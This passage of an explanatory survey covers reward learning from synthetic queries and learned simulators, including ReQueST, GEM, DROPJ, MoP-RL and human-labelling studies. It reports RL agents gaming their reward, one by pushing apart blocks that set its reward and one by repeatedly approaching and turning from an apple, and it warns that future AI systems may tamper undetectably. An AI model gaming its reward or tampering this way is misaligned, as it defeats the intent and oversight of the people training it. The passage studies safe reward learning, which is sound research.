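People also could not identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento used cars and horses instead. Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, repeated the experiments with a better generator. On MNIST, the generated queries beat random selection at first, but accuracy dropped after about 350 labels because the newer pictures were too ambiguous to label reliably. On cars and horses, the method did clearly worse than random selection. Mayer and Timofte therefore proposed generating a picture the classifier is uncertain about, finding the real picture that most resembles it and having people label that one. This beat random selection on eight of ten benchmarks, but it needs a pool that already contains something similar, so it cannot query cases that nobody has recorded.

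Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, made use of the ambiguity by generating rows of pictures that gradually turned from one class into another, such as from a 0 into an 8, and asking people to mark where the change happened. In simulation, a classifier learned more from these marks than from labels on single pictures. However, when ten people marked 30 such rows, they saw no change of class in eight of them, including five of the ten meant to turn shoes into handbags.

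In all three projects, the generator stayed the same once the queries began. *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* (2019) criticises Zhu and Bento's method for this and for its simple acquisition function. It trains the generator and the classifier together instead. ReQueST also trains its generator in advance, but it uses four acquisition functions and explicitly limits how unrealistic a query may become.

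### From recorded data to a deployed agent

Reddy and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the training environment. They can come from random actions or from a careful human demonstrator, and nobody has to judge them.
2. Train a generative model on these trajectories. One part learns which states the agent may start in, and the other, the dynamics model, learns which state follows from a given state and action.
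3. For each acquisition function $J$, search for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$.
4. Ask the user to label every step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels collected so far, and return to step 3 until the user is satisfied.
6. Deploy an agent that plans its actions with the dynamics model and the learned reward.

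In step 3, $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the generative model assigns to the trajectory,

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The formula has no term for how likely an action is, so the search is free to choose actions that no sensible agent would take. The reward models and the generative model are neural networks (or other smooth functions), which means that a computer can work out how a small change to any state or action would affect the total. The search follows these gradients uphill.

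When the states are images, searching over every pixel would be impractical. For Car Racing, a simple video game, Reddy and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The dynamics model, a recurrent network, predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the chosen action. The search runs over these lists, and the autoencoder then turns the resulting sequence into a video clip for the user.

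Because the user labels single steps, a query can settle disagreements about a step that comparing whole trajectories could not. However, each clip takes more work to label.

Step 6 also matters for safety. Even with a perfect reward model, an agent that learned by trial and error would have to enter a dangerous state in the real environment at least once to find out what leads there. ReQueST's agent instead uses model-predictive control. It tries out sequences of actions in the dynamics model, carries out the beginning of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, observes the result and plans again. If the dynamics model is accurate, the agent can predict a crash before it acts.

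Collecting the first trajectories for ReQueST can still be dangerous. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original dynamics model was trained on data from random exploration, which may include unsafe behaviour. For example, a car that steers at random will end up on the grass. After this initial collection, ReQueST can learn which states are unsafe without visiting any more of them. Using careful demonstrations instead of random exploration may leave the model with little data about what happens off the road.

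### Four acquisition functions

Reddy and colleagues describe their four acquisition functions as tractable proxies for the value of information. In each round, ReQueST synthesises a separate query for each function.

The first one seeks disagreement. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities that reward model $m$ assigns to the three labels for one step, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $M$ models. The disagreement about that step is

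$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Suppose three models put probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 on "unsafe" and the rest on "neutral". The average for "unsafe" is 0.65, the three divergences are 0.38, 0.38 and 1.18 bits, and their mean is 0.65 bits.

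This equals the information gain of 0.65 bits computed from the same three predictions. A little algebra shows that the two quantities are always equal when the ensemble is used in place of the posterior. Disagreement in this sense therefore shares the main advantage of information gain, which is that it ignores steps where the labels are merely noisy.

However, the models in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong, and two of the other acquisition functions search for such mistakes at the extremes of predicted reward. Maximising predicted reward produces the behaviour that the reward models currently rate highest, which is roughly what an agent would do if the user deployed it now. This query is likely to reveal any flaw in the reward models that an agent could exploit, and it previews the agent's behaviour, which helps the user decide when to stop. Minimising predicted reward produces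 the behaviour that the models rate lowest. This behaviour is often unsafe, and the labels then teach the models more about unsafe states. If it is harmless, the labels correct an error that would have made the agent needlessly cautious.

The last acquisition function ignores the predictions and favours novelty, meaning trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled. If every reward model rates a trap as neutral, disagreement about it is low and its predicted reward is neither the highest nor the lowest, so only the novelty function favours trajectories that reach it. Once the user has labelled a few states in the trap as unsafe, the models may start to disagree about where its edges are, and the disagreement queries can trace them.

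Videos on the project page of Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show trajectories the search finds in Car Racing, where the car should cover as much new road as possible and stay off the grass.

| Acquisition function | Error it is meant to expose | Car Racing query |
|---|---|---|
| Highest disagreement | Judgements that the labels leave open | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that scores well | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
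| Lowest predicted reward | Unsafe states the models have not learned, or harmless ones they rate too low | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Greatest novelty | Mistakes far from any labelled case | The car stays still |

These queries come from a fully trained reward model, so the one with the highest predicted reward shows ordinary good driving. Early in training, the same search might have found a car spinning on the spot, if the model happened to give that a high score.

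### Realistic and informative queries

The term $\lambda \log p(\tau)$ keeps the search close to trajectories that are likely under the generative model. Without it, the search could exploit the reward models, much as an agent does, by finding meaningless images on which their outputs differ greatly.

A small invented example shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that an action will move a car forward by 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that the acquisition function rises by one point for every metre the car moves. If the car moves $s$ metres, the search maximises

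$$s - \frac{\lambda}{2}(s-1)^2,$$

apart from a constant, and the maximum is at $s = 1 + 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the query shows the car moving 1.1 metres, which looks normal. With $\lambda = 1$ it moves 2 metres, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it jumps 11 metres. The last query scores best on the acquisition function, but nothing like it will ever happen, so the label may be of little use.

Two common methods for this search are shooting and collocation. Shooting optimises only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model computes all the later states, so every trajectory is feasible according to that model. Collocation optimises the states as well as the actions, and adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, wherever one state does not follow from the one before. It can therefore place a car in a ditch without finding actions that would steer it there. As $\lambda$ grows,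 the penalty forces the states to follow the dynamics, and collocation comes to resemble shooting.

Shooting limits the queries to trajectories that are possible under the dynamics model, but the model can be wrong about what is possible in the real world. If it has wrongly learned that cars can pass through walls, a shooting search can produce a query in which one does, and the designer gets no warning.

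In the Car Racing videos, loosening the constraint made three of the four queries less realistic and more extreme without changing their general character. The novelty query changed completely. Under the tight constraint the car stayed where it was, but under the loose one it headed for the edge of the map, where the track ends and the screen shows only white. The user has certainly labelled nothing like this, but whether a label would help depends on whether the agent could ever get there.

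Leike and Reddy report that the best balance between realism and information varied across tasks. In Car Racing, queries that had to be feasible worked best. This fits poorly with the idea that a learner benefits from bold hypotheticals, but Car Racing also had the most complicated dynamics of the tasks, so an infeasible clip was most likely to be a meaningless image there.

### Experiments with simulated users

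Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on digit classification, a two-dimensional navigation task and Car Racing. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the labels, so the results involve no human judgement. The program made none of the errors people make when tired or careless, and it gave a definite answer to every query, including images that might have baffled a person. The cat and dog pictures of Zhu and Bento show how much such tests can understate the difficulty of labelling for people.

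The main baselines learned from real trajectories in the training environment. One took random actions, and the other followed the current reward model and requested labels for the resulting behaviour, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent started in different states in the training and test environments, so that a reward model had to be right about situations that the training environment seldom or never produced.

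The digit task treats classification as a one-step decision. The state is an MNIST picture, the action is a guess at the digit, and a correct guess earns the reward. The test environment contains different digits from the training one. The navigation task uses the small square with a trap near one corner, and the agent starts in that corner only at test time.

ReQueST's reward models worked significantly better in the new environments than the baselines' did. In navigation, Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST detected 100% of the unsafe states, while the baseline agents failed 75% of the time. The first figure measures a reward model's accuracy and the second measures an agent's behaviour, so the crash rates in Leike and Reddy's published learning curves are a fairer comparison. ReQueST's agents crashed about 90% of the time after the first few queries and almost never by the end. The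 baseline agents' crash rates stayed between roughly 70% and 90% regardless of the number of labels.

ReQueST's agents reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of attempts, and in a sizeable minority they avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal. Most of the baseline agents hit the trap, and almost none reached the goal. In Car Racing, ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

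ReQueST has two advantages in these comparisons. It can show the user states that the training environment does not produce, and it can choose the most useful ones. To separate the two effects, Reddy and colleagues also had the simulated user label random trajectories drawn from the generative model. Optimised queries produced better reward models than these random samples did, so the choice of query accounts for part of the improvement. Access to unfamiliar states still matters a great deal, because no acquisition function could have found a state near the trap if the generative model had never produced one.

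### Where the advantage came from

The digit experiments do not test whether ReQueST can generate an unfamiliar digit, because its generative model had trained on pictures of all ten, including those that appeared only in the test environment. The comparison with the baselines is also limited, because they took their queries from the training environment, whereas an ordinary pool-based learner with the same unlabelled pictures could have asked about real examples of the test digits.

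The navigation task gave ReQueST an even larger advantage. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and each query consisted of a single step. The search could therefore place the agent next to the trap and ask about one move, without finding a route there from the training corner. The task is a good test of whether the acquisition functions can find a trap in a region that the algorithm's model already includes, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned generator would have included that region.

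Car Racing comes closest to the full method, because its dynamics model was a neural network and its queries were video clips. The researchers also varied which of the four kinds of query the algorithm used. Leike and Reddy report that how useful each kind was depended on the task and on how much training data the algorithm had collected.

ReQueST's main results come from using all four kinds of query together, so they do not show how much the search for uncertainty contributed on its own. Rahtz and colleagues later ran a 3D study without the disagreement and novelty queries, keeping only those that maximise or minimise predicted reward.

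When the training and test environments had the same starting states, synthetic queries did no better than real ones, and sometimes worse. Zhu and Bento had found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Generated pictures helped on unfamiliar handwriting, but accuracy declined on familiar handwriting. The explanation is probably similar in both cases. If real behaviour already covers the situations the agent will meet, a synthetic query can use up a label on one it will never meet, and a flawed generator adds errors.

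For a designer, the expected difference between training and deployment therefore matters more than the choice of acquisition function. A robot vacuum cleaner that will work in the flat where it trained can learn from its real journeys there. If it may later work near an open staircase, real journeys through a flat without stairs will not produce the relevant labels, but a generator that models stairs could.

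### A comparison by another group

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, tried ReQueST on a different kind of problem and got much worse results. Their agent watches one demonstration of someone moving simple shapes into place, then has to achieve the same goal from a new arrangement. A single demonstration leaves the goal ambiguous. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the goal may have been to put it to the right of the circle, close to the square, or close to both.

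Netanyahu and colleagues developed an algorithm called Graph-based Equivalence Mappings (GEM) for this problem and used ReQueST as a baseline. GEM represents the goal as a graph in which an edge between two shapes means that their relative position matters. In each round it proposes a change, for example that one edge is unnecessary or that a pair of shapes may rotate freely around each other. It then trains a new reward function on this hypothesis and synthesises a state $s$ that maximises

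$$R_{\text{new}}(s) - \lambda R_{\text{old}}(s),$$

where $\lambda$ is now only a weight on the old reward function. The result is an arrangement that is acceptable under the new hypothesis and unacceptable under the old one. If the labeller accepts it, GEM keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the old hypothesis.

On eight tasks with a simulated labeller, GEM learned reward functions that worked in new arrangements, while ReQueST failed on all of them. Netanyahu and colleagues gave both algorithms the same graph-based form of reward function and the same starting demonstration. They then tested both on a ninth task with three people, who each answered 30 questions from each algorithm, and GEM again did significantly better.

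Part of GEM's advantage comes from assumptions that suit these tasks. It starts with two possible kinds of equivalence, under rotation and under changes of distance, and only has to learn where each applies. If it learns that a pair may rotate freely, it can generate unlimited equivalent versions of every arrangement it has seen and train on those without asking people for more input. Versions of GEM without the equivalences, or with a graph that always connected every pair, succeeded on only some of the eight tasks.

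The assumptions were not sufficient either, because GEM with randomly generated queries failed on all eight tasks, just as ReQueST did. Queries designed to test one specific hypothesis about the goal did work. ReQueST's disagreement queries do something similar when the ensemble members represent different hypotheses. But the members differ because of randomness in training, so even a hypothesis as simple as "only the distance between the circles matters" may not be represented by any of them.

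## Can people judge synthetic behaviour?

In ReQueST's original experiments, a program answered every query, however strange the image, but people may not be able to. In 1992 Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten characters, using an algorithm that composed its own images and asked people to identify them. Settles recounts that many of the images were hybrids of several characters, with no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a blur about halfway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

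### Why doubtful cases are hard to label

Binary search is an efficient way to find the boundary between two categories. It starts with one picture that people call a 5 and another that they call a 7, and a person labels the picture halfway between them. That picture replaces whichever of the two has the same label, and the process repeats. After seven answers, the two remaining pictures differ by less than 1% of the original difference. In theory every answer provides a full bit of information, but a person will probably stop seeing any difference between the pictures well before the seventh.

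Synthetic examples are hard to judge partly because the pictures can be poor. Averaging the pixels of a 5 and a 7 gives two faint, overlapping characters, which nobody would write. A good generative model can instead blend the shapes into something that looks handwritten. But people also have no exact boundary to report. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies showing that people are usually inconsistent about where a concept ends, and a sharper picture of an ambiguous character doesn't change that. Judging also gets harder as the classifier improves, because a nearly correct classifier is uncertain mostly about cases that people find ambiguous too.

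Researchers can sometimes avoid human labels. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes how Chen and others (2021) generated heart scans in regions where their model was uncertain and used a physics simulation to label them. This made labelling up to ten times as efficient as with randomly generated scans. A simulation can supply the amount of calcium in a scan, but not a passenger's preference between two car journeys.

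Synthetic queries are not always harder to label than real ones. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences about films. Their variational autoencoder could turn any point in its compressed space into a sentence, so the algorithm picked points near the classifier's boundary. In each of three runs, Schumann labelled 500 sentences from each method without knowing which method had produced them, and could skip any that were neutral or made no sense.

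| Source of the sentences | Skipped | Median labelling time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, moving in one direction along the boundary | 20.9% | 1.9 s | 5 words |
| Generated, in random directions along the boundary | 28.1% | 1.4 s | 4 words |
| Real, chosen at random | 36.8% | 4.1 s | 9 words |
| Real, closest to the classifier's boundary | 39.0% | 4.2 s | 10 words |

The generated sentences were easy to label largely because they were short stock phrases, such as "a complete mess". About half of the labelled ones appeared word for word in the pool of 1.2 million real sentences. The classifier learned more per minute of labelling from generated sentences, but more per label from the real sentences that most resembled them. The experiment shows that a generator can produce readable queries near a classifier's boundary, though many were neither new nor ambiguous to a person.

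### Apples, cliffs and reward sketches

A video of behaviour gives a labeller more context than a single character does, but a learned simulator can make more kinds of mistakes in generating it. Rahtz and colleagues tested whether people could supply all the data that ReQueST needs in a 3D environment. Their agent sees an arena in first person through small colour images. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

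The task has two versions. In the cliff version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The other version contains two red blocks. The distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives, so an agent that pushes the blocks is tampering with its own reward. Each version comes in three sizes, with the hazards closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

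Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena. They were told to see as much of it as possible from many angles, without falling, touching the blocks or concentrating on eating apples. Rahtz and colleagues trained the world model on the resulting trajectories, of which there were about 15,000.

Contractors then judged clips from this world model by drawing reward sketches. In a reward sketch, the height of a curve drawn with a mouse shows how well the agent is doing at each moment, here on a scale from −10 to 10. Contractors drew 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 if one was far away, and higher values as the agent approached it. They dropped the curve to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a red block. Sketching a 50-frame clip took about 90 seconds and gave a reward for every frame.

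In the first round of feedback, one contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random actions, and Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on these sketches. They then used gradients to find action sequences that maximised or minimised predicted reward, and synthesised 100 clips of each kind. In the second round, a contractor sketched these clips in two hours, for a total of ten person-hours. The agent used the improved reward model and the world model to plan its actions.

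In the cliff version, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations than standard reinforcement learning. All the violations during training were mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent learned from the true reward and ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half its episodes.

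In the version with red blocks, the standard agent barely did the task. It pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. Only the ReQueST agent could collect apples there, because its reward came from human judgements of the images and not from the blocks. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, because the blocks were close to its route in the smaller arenas.

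The form of the judgement also mattered. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the experiment with the three labels from the original ReQueST (good, unsafe and neutral), and the resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so "good" rarely applied. With a sketch, people could reward progress in any clip where an apple was visible.

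The study did not use disagreement queries, so it does not show whether people can judge clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Such clips are more likely to be in-between cases like those that caused Baum and Lang's approach to fail. The study also does not show how much the optimised clips helped, because it does not compare the reward models from the first and second rounds or include a comparison with 200 additional random clips. Rahtz and colleagues trained reward models on fractions of the sketches and found that the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. But each fraction mixed random and optimised clips, so the result does not show the effect of either kind on its own.

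The instructions for the sketches also left a gap because they rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 points for when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, and then dropped to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. This usually meant that an apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it. Sometimes, however, the agent hacked the reward by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning away sharply, which more careful sketching could not have prevented.

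The images were also flawed, with apples flickering in and out of view and some long clips dissolving into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that these flaws, more than careless sketching, explain most of the reward model's errors. To find bad sketches, they trained a small reward model, looked at the sketches it fitted worst, corrected the mistakes and repeated the process. But a reward model's error on held-out sketches did not reliably predict how well the agent would perform, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment. The designer of a real robot could not do this without risking accidents.

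### Driving inside the learned simulator

A designer can have a person act out revealing behaviour instead of having an optimiser search for it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) do this with DROPJ, the method they present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They trained a world model on 600 episodes of the game Car Racing that they had played themselves, including some deliberately unsafe driving. A person then used the arrow keys to drive inside the learned simulator, where going off the road does no damage, for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. The algorithm cut the recordings into short clips, showed people random pairs of them, and trained a reward model on their choices.

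Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the two ways of generating clips by training ReQueST and a simpler variant of DROPJ on the same three labels. A real person labelled the clips from both.

| | ReQueST's optimiser | A person driving |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the clips | Over 3 minutes of computation per 50-step clip | About 5 minutes of play in all |
| Diversity score | 14.38 | 25.64 |
| Return | Lower | Higher (p = 0.0605) |
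| Time on the grass | No difference | No difference |

With ReQueST's best model, the labeller would have had to wait about four hours for 75 clips. The diversity score treats each state as a vector and measures how much the vectors' directions differ within a short stretch of a clip, so a car that stays still scores close to zero.

The evidence for the higher return is weak. The p-value, from a one-sided test, is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test compared ten drives by the best model from each method, so it does not measure how much the results would vary with another labeller or training run.

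The comparison was also made in a setting where ReQueST has little to offer. The tracks varied at random, but the test tracks were of the same kind as those in the recordings, and the original experiments had already found that synthetic queries bring no advantage when training and test conditions match. A few regions appeared only in ReQueST's clips, and Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these were probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. But rare situations are the main reason to synthesise queries, and a person can act out only the ones they think of. The driver also doesn't know where the reward model is wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose combining the methods by having a person drive first and then running a few rounds of optimisation to fill the gaps.

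Asking for preferences improved the results more clearly than changing the generator did. People took about seven seconds to choose between two clips and less than two to label a single step, but after 20 minutes of either kind of feedback, the agents trained on preferences earned considerably more reward. But preferences alone did not keep the car off the grass any better.

### Reasons for a preference

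DROPJ therefore also asks for safety justifications. For each pair, the labeller first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the algorithm records a preference for it on safety grounds. If both are safe, the labeller picks the better one, and the algorithm records a weaker preference.

The strength of a preference enters through the target of the training loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the first clip being better, and $\mu$ the target. The loss is

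$$-\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p).$$

In the main experiments, the target $\mu$ is 1 when only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 when both are safe and the labeller prefers the first. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.75$, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of 1.1 between the two total rewards. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the loss gradient with respect to this gap is proportional to $|p - \mu|$, so when the reward model scores the two clips equally, at $p = 0.5$, the gradient is twice as large for the safety preference.

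Kazantzidis and colleagues describe their result as a theorem that justifications make a reward model prioritise safety. The proof concerns how strongly training adjusts the model when its predictions are uncertain, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee safe behaviour. The scheme also records two unsafe clips as equally bad, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a car spinning off the road.

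In Car Racing, the justifications added about half a second to each answer. With them, the car slowed down for turns and spent significantly less time on the grass than it did with plain preferences. It also earned significantly less reward than the best version without justifications, a trade-off that makes sense for driving in a city centre but perhaps not for racing.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The labeller named the most serious hazard in a pair, and each hazard had its own target. When the target for grass was lowered from 1 to 0.95, the car hit almost no potholes but drove on the grass more often. When Kazantzidis and colleagues gave collisions a lower priority, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them. The labellers identify the hazards, but the targets the designer sets determine how the agent trades one hazard against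 another, and their side effects are hard to predict.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of the answers to test how much error the method could tolerate. They distinguished critical queries, where at least one clip shows something unsafe, from the rest. When they changed 60% of the non-critical answers at random, the agent trained with justifications lost some reward but still hardly touched the grass, while the agents trained on plain preferences got much worse. Mistakes on critical queries were far more harmful. The justifications gave some protection up to an error rate of 10%, but beyond 15% every version failed.

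It therefore matters how often people get the critical cases wrong, and the study's evidence on this comes from only two labellers. One gave the answers for the main experiments, and a second later answered the same 600 queries for DROPJ. The results were as follows:

| Outcome | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Both answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
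| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |

Both labellers skipped the other 172 queries. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the critical queries and 23% of the rest. The 2% is well below the error rate at which the agent failed, but the labellers understood the instructions equally well and could skip the hardest cases. Without that option, they might have disagreed on as many as 38 of the 325 critical queries in the table (12%), and perhaps on some of the 172 as well. Disagreement is not the same as error, but this suggests that letting labellers skip may have helped keep the labels reliable.

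The agents trained on the two sets of answers earned about the same reward and stayed off the grass. The second labeller had called most borderline cases safe, while the first had called them unsafe or skipped them, and the agent trained on the second labeller's answers drove close to the edge of the road slightly more often. People's labels can be inconsistent near the edge of a road, as Baum and Lang found at the boundary between two digits, and this inconsistency can affect how an agent behaves.

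Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried to catch mistakes automatically. They trained an ensemble of reward models on answers they had checked. If a new answer differed too much from the ensemble's average prediction, or the models' predictions varied too much, the labeller had to look again. In a preliminary test, this easily found obvious mistakes among answers they had deliberately corrupted. In normal use, it could also flag a correct answer that would fix a mistake shared by the whole ensemble, and a tired labeller may change that answer to match the ensemble.

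### When labellers may answer "cannot tell"

The failure of Baum and Lang's experiment led Angluin and colleagues to study learners whose teacher may reply "I don't know". In their model, an adversary chooses which questions get this reply, up to a fixed limit, and repeating a question always brings the same reply. The learner may classify the unanswerable items in any way but must classify everything else correctly. The reasoning is that if people cannot say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the learner's label for it doesn't matter.

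They also studied a teacher who gives wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know". Any class of concepts that an algorithm can learn efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently with "I don't know" replies, if the learner can also propose a complete hypothesis and receive a correct counterexample whenever that hypothesis is wrong. Whether the reverse is true was an open question. For some concepts, though, learning from wrong answers takes vastly more questions than learning from "I don't know" replies. The result supports letting people skip questions, since a missing label does less harm than a guess recorded as an answer.

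Unanswerable cases are harder to dismiss when an agent plans with a world model. The agent chooses actions by scoring predicted images, and some of those images will be as blurred as the ones people could not judge. If the reward model happens to give a blurred image a high score, the agent will favour the actions predicted to produce it.

The experiments treated unreadable clips differently. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to draw 0 if the video was too blurred or distorted to follow, the same value as for a clear view with no apple. This teaches the reward model to give blurred clips no reward, which is useful if it had rated them highly. But it also labels a fall as harmless if nobody could make it out. Kazantzidis and colleagues let labellers skip such clips, so the reward model received neither false judgements nor corrections from them.

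Of the 600 queries, 29% were skipped by both labellers and 35% by at least one. Some of the skipped clips were readable, because the instructions also told labellers to skip some pairs that had no sensible answer, for example when one car was driving onto the grass and the other was coming off it. In the version with potholes and other cars, the world model produced more glitches, so labellers had to skip more queries.

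DROPJ picks pairs at random, so skipped queries waste little more than time. A search for disagreement could waste far more time. If a labeller skips a clip, the reward models learn nothing and continue to disagree about it, so the search may return almost the same clip. One remedy is to learn which queries people cannot answer and avoid them. Angluin and colleagues describe a model, proposed by Frazier and others in 1994, in which the learner has to predict the teacher's "I don't know" replies as well as the yes and no answers.

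### Hypothetical and real judgements

Even a confident judgement of a synthetic clip is useful only if the person would judge the same behaviour the same way in reality. The evidence that they would is indirect. Agents trained on judgements of simulated clips behaved fairly well in the actual environments. In Car Racing, some drives by the best preference-trained agent came close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward. This would be unlikely if people's judgements of the simulated clips had been badly wrong. But an agent's success also depends on its planning and on the accuracy of the world model, so it is a poor measure of the judgements.

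A direct test would have the same people judge a real event and its simulated counterpart. Neither study did this, although Rahtz and colleagues had suitable material. To check their world model, they started it from a real image, gave it the actions of a real trajectory and compared the predicted images with the recorded ones. Contractors could have sketched a curve for each version, and the difference between the curves would have shown how much the simulation changed their judgement.

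A crude simulation can be good enough when the hazard is obvious. Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained their world model on 25 episodes instead of 600, and it could then barely reproduce a turn. The person drove in this poorer simulator and gave the same number of answers. The agent trained on those answers still stayed on the road most of the time, particularly when the person also gave justifications. With only ten episodes, it could do little more than drive in a straight line.

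People don't always have to see the harm either. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after removing every recording that contained a safety violation, so the world model's training data included no falls. Contractors sketched rewards for a new set of clips generated by this model, and the agent was about as safe as before. They had been giving −10 for coming too close to the edge, which they could recognise without seeing a fall. This doesn't work when there is no warning. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the last safe moment looks just like the one before it. Both groups suggest recording similar but harmless accidents, such as a robot dropping plastic cups, so that the simulator can show what a fall looks like.

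A reward model can learn the wrong rule even from accurate judgements. The Car Racing agents coped when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when both changed. The labellers had objected to driving on grass, and the reward model had apparently learned to avoid green and stay on grey. Clips with other colours might have prevented this, but a world model trained only on the original game was unlikely to produce any.

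Most people would also recognise the hazards in these studies, such as a cliff or a collision. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise an unsafe state, but warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that people cannot detect. The labeller would then confidently call the clip safe, rather than skip it or hesitate over it.

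## Queries from learned simulators and designed environments

Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST's search is slow. Three of its four kinds of query also show behaviour that the agent may have no reason to choose. Another way to get queries is to run planners and policies inside the learned simulator. A planner tries many courses of action before settling on one, and a policy trained on a plausible reward shows what an agent would do if that reward were correct. A designer can also change the simulated environment so that different rewards lead to visibly different behaviour.

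### Queries as a by-product of planning

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, took their queries from the leftovers of a standard planner, the cross-entropy method. The planner starts with a broad random distribution over sequences of actions and repeats four steps:

1. Draw many sequences from the distribution.
2. Predict with the dynamics model which trajectory each sequence leads to.
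3. Keep the few trajectories with the highest predicted reward.
4. Fit the distribution to their actions and draw again.

The robot replans in this way after every action. At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some trajectories from every planning round. It then asks people to compare the pairs with the highest information gain. Trajectories from the first round are nearly random, while those from the last round show roughly what the robot would do now. Pairs taken only from the last round might look too similar to compare, but including that round is still important because it lets people see a flaw in the learned reward while the behaviour is only a plan. People also have less work than with ReQueST, since they compare whole trajectories.

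MoP-RL can also use a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to copy them, runs the policy in the simulator with varying amounts of random action, and assumes that the noisier runs are worse. This produces ranked pairs without any labelling.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a method that learns without a simulator. In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons each, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs and PEBBLE after 200. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL needed only 18. These figures leave out the 1,000 runs that MoP-RL used to learn the dynamics and the 150 that PEBBLE used for initial exploration. For a single user, MoP-RL without demonstrations therefore needed about three times as many runs in total as PEBBLE. MoP-RL becomes more efficient with several users, because the dynamics don't depend on anyone's preferences and the robot can reuse the model.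 If PEBBLE could also reuse its exploration, the two methods would need the same total number of runs for five users.

When the agent saw the maze only as images, PEBBLE never reached the goal, even with more runs in total. MoP-RL reached it in 25% of attempts, and in 69% with ten demonstrations. A program that made no mistakes and skipped near-ties supplied all the preferences. The two methods also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the leftover trajectories contributed.

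### Optimism about the reward, pessimism about the simulator

MoP-RL's planner uses a single estimate of the reward, so its plans all aim for the same kind of behaviour. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) instead generates behaviour for each of several plausible rewards. It considers an offline setting, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot act in the real environment. Its motivating example is intensive care, where a wrong dose can kill a patient but a doctor can say which of two courses of treatment went better.

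Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. Train five dynamics models on random samples of the recordings, and five reward models on random samples of the preferences collected so far.
2. For each reward model, find the policy that earns the most reward in the simulator, after subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
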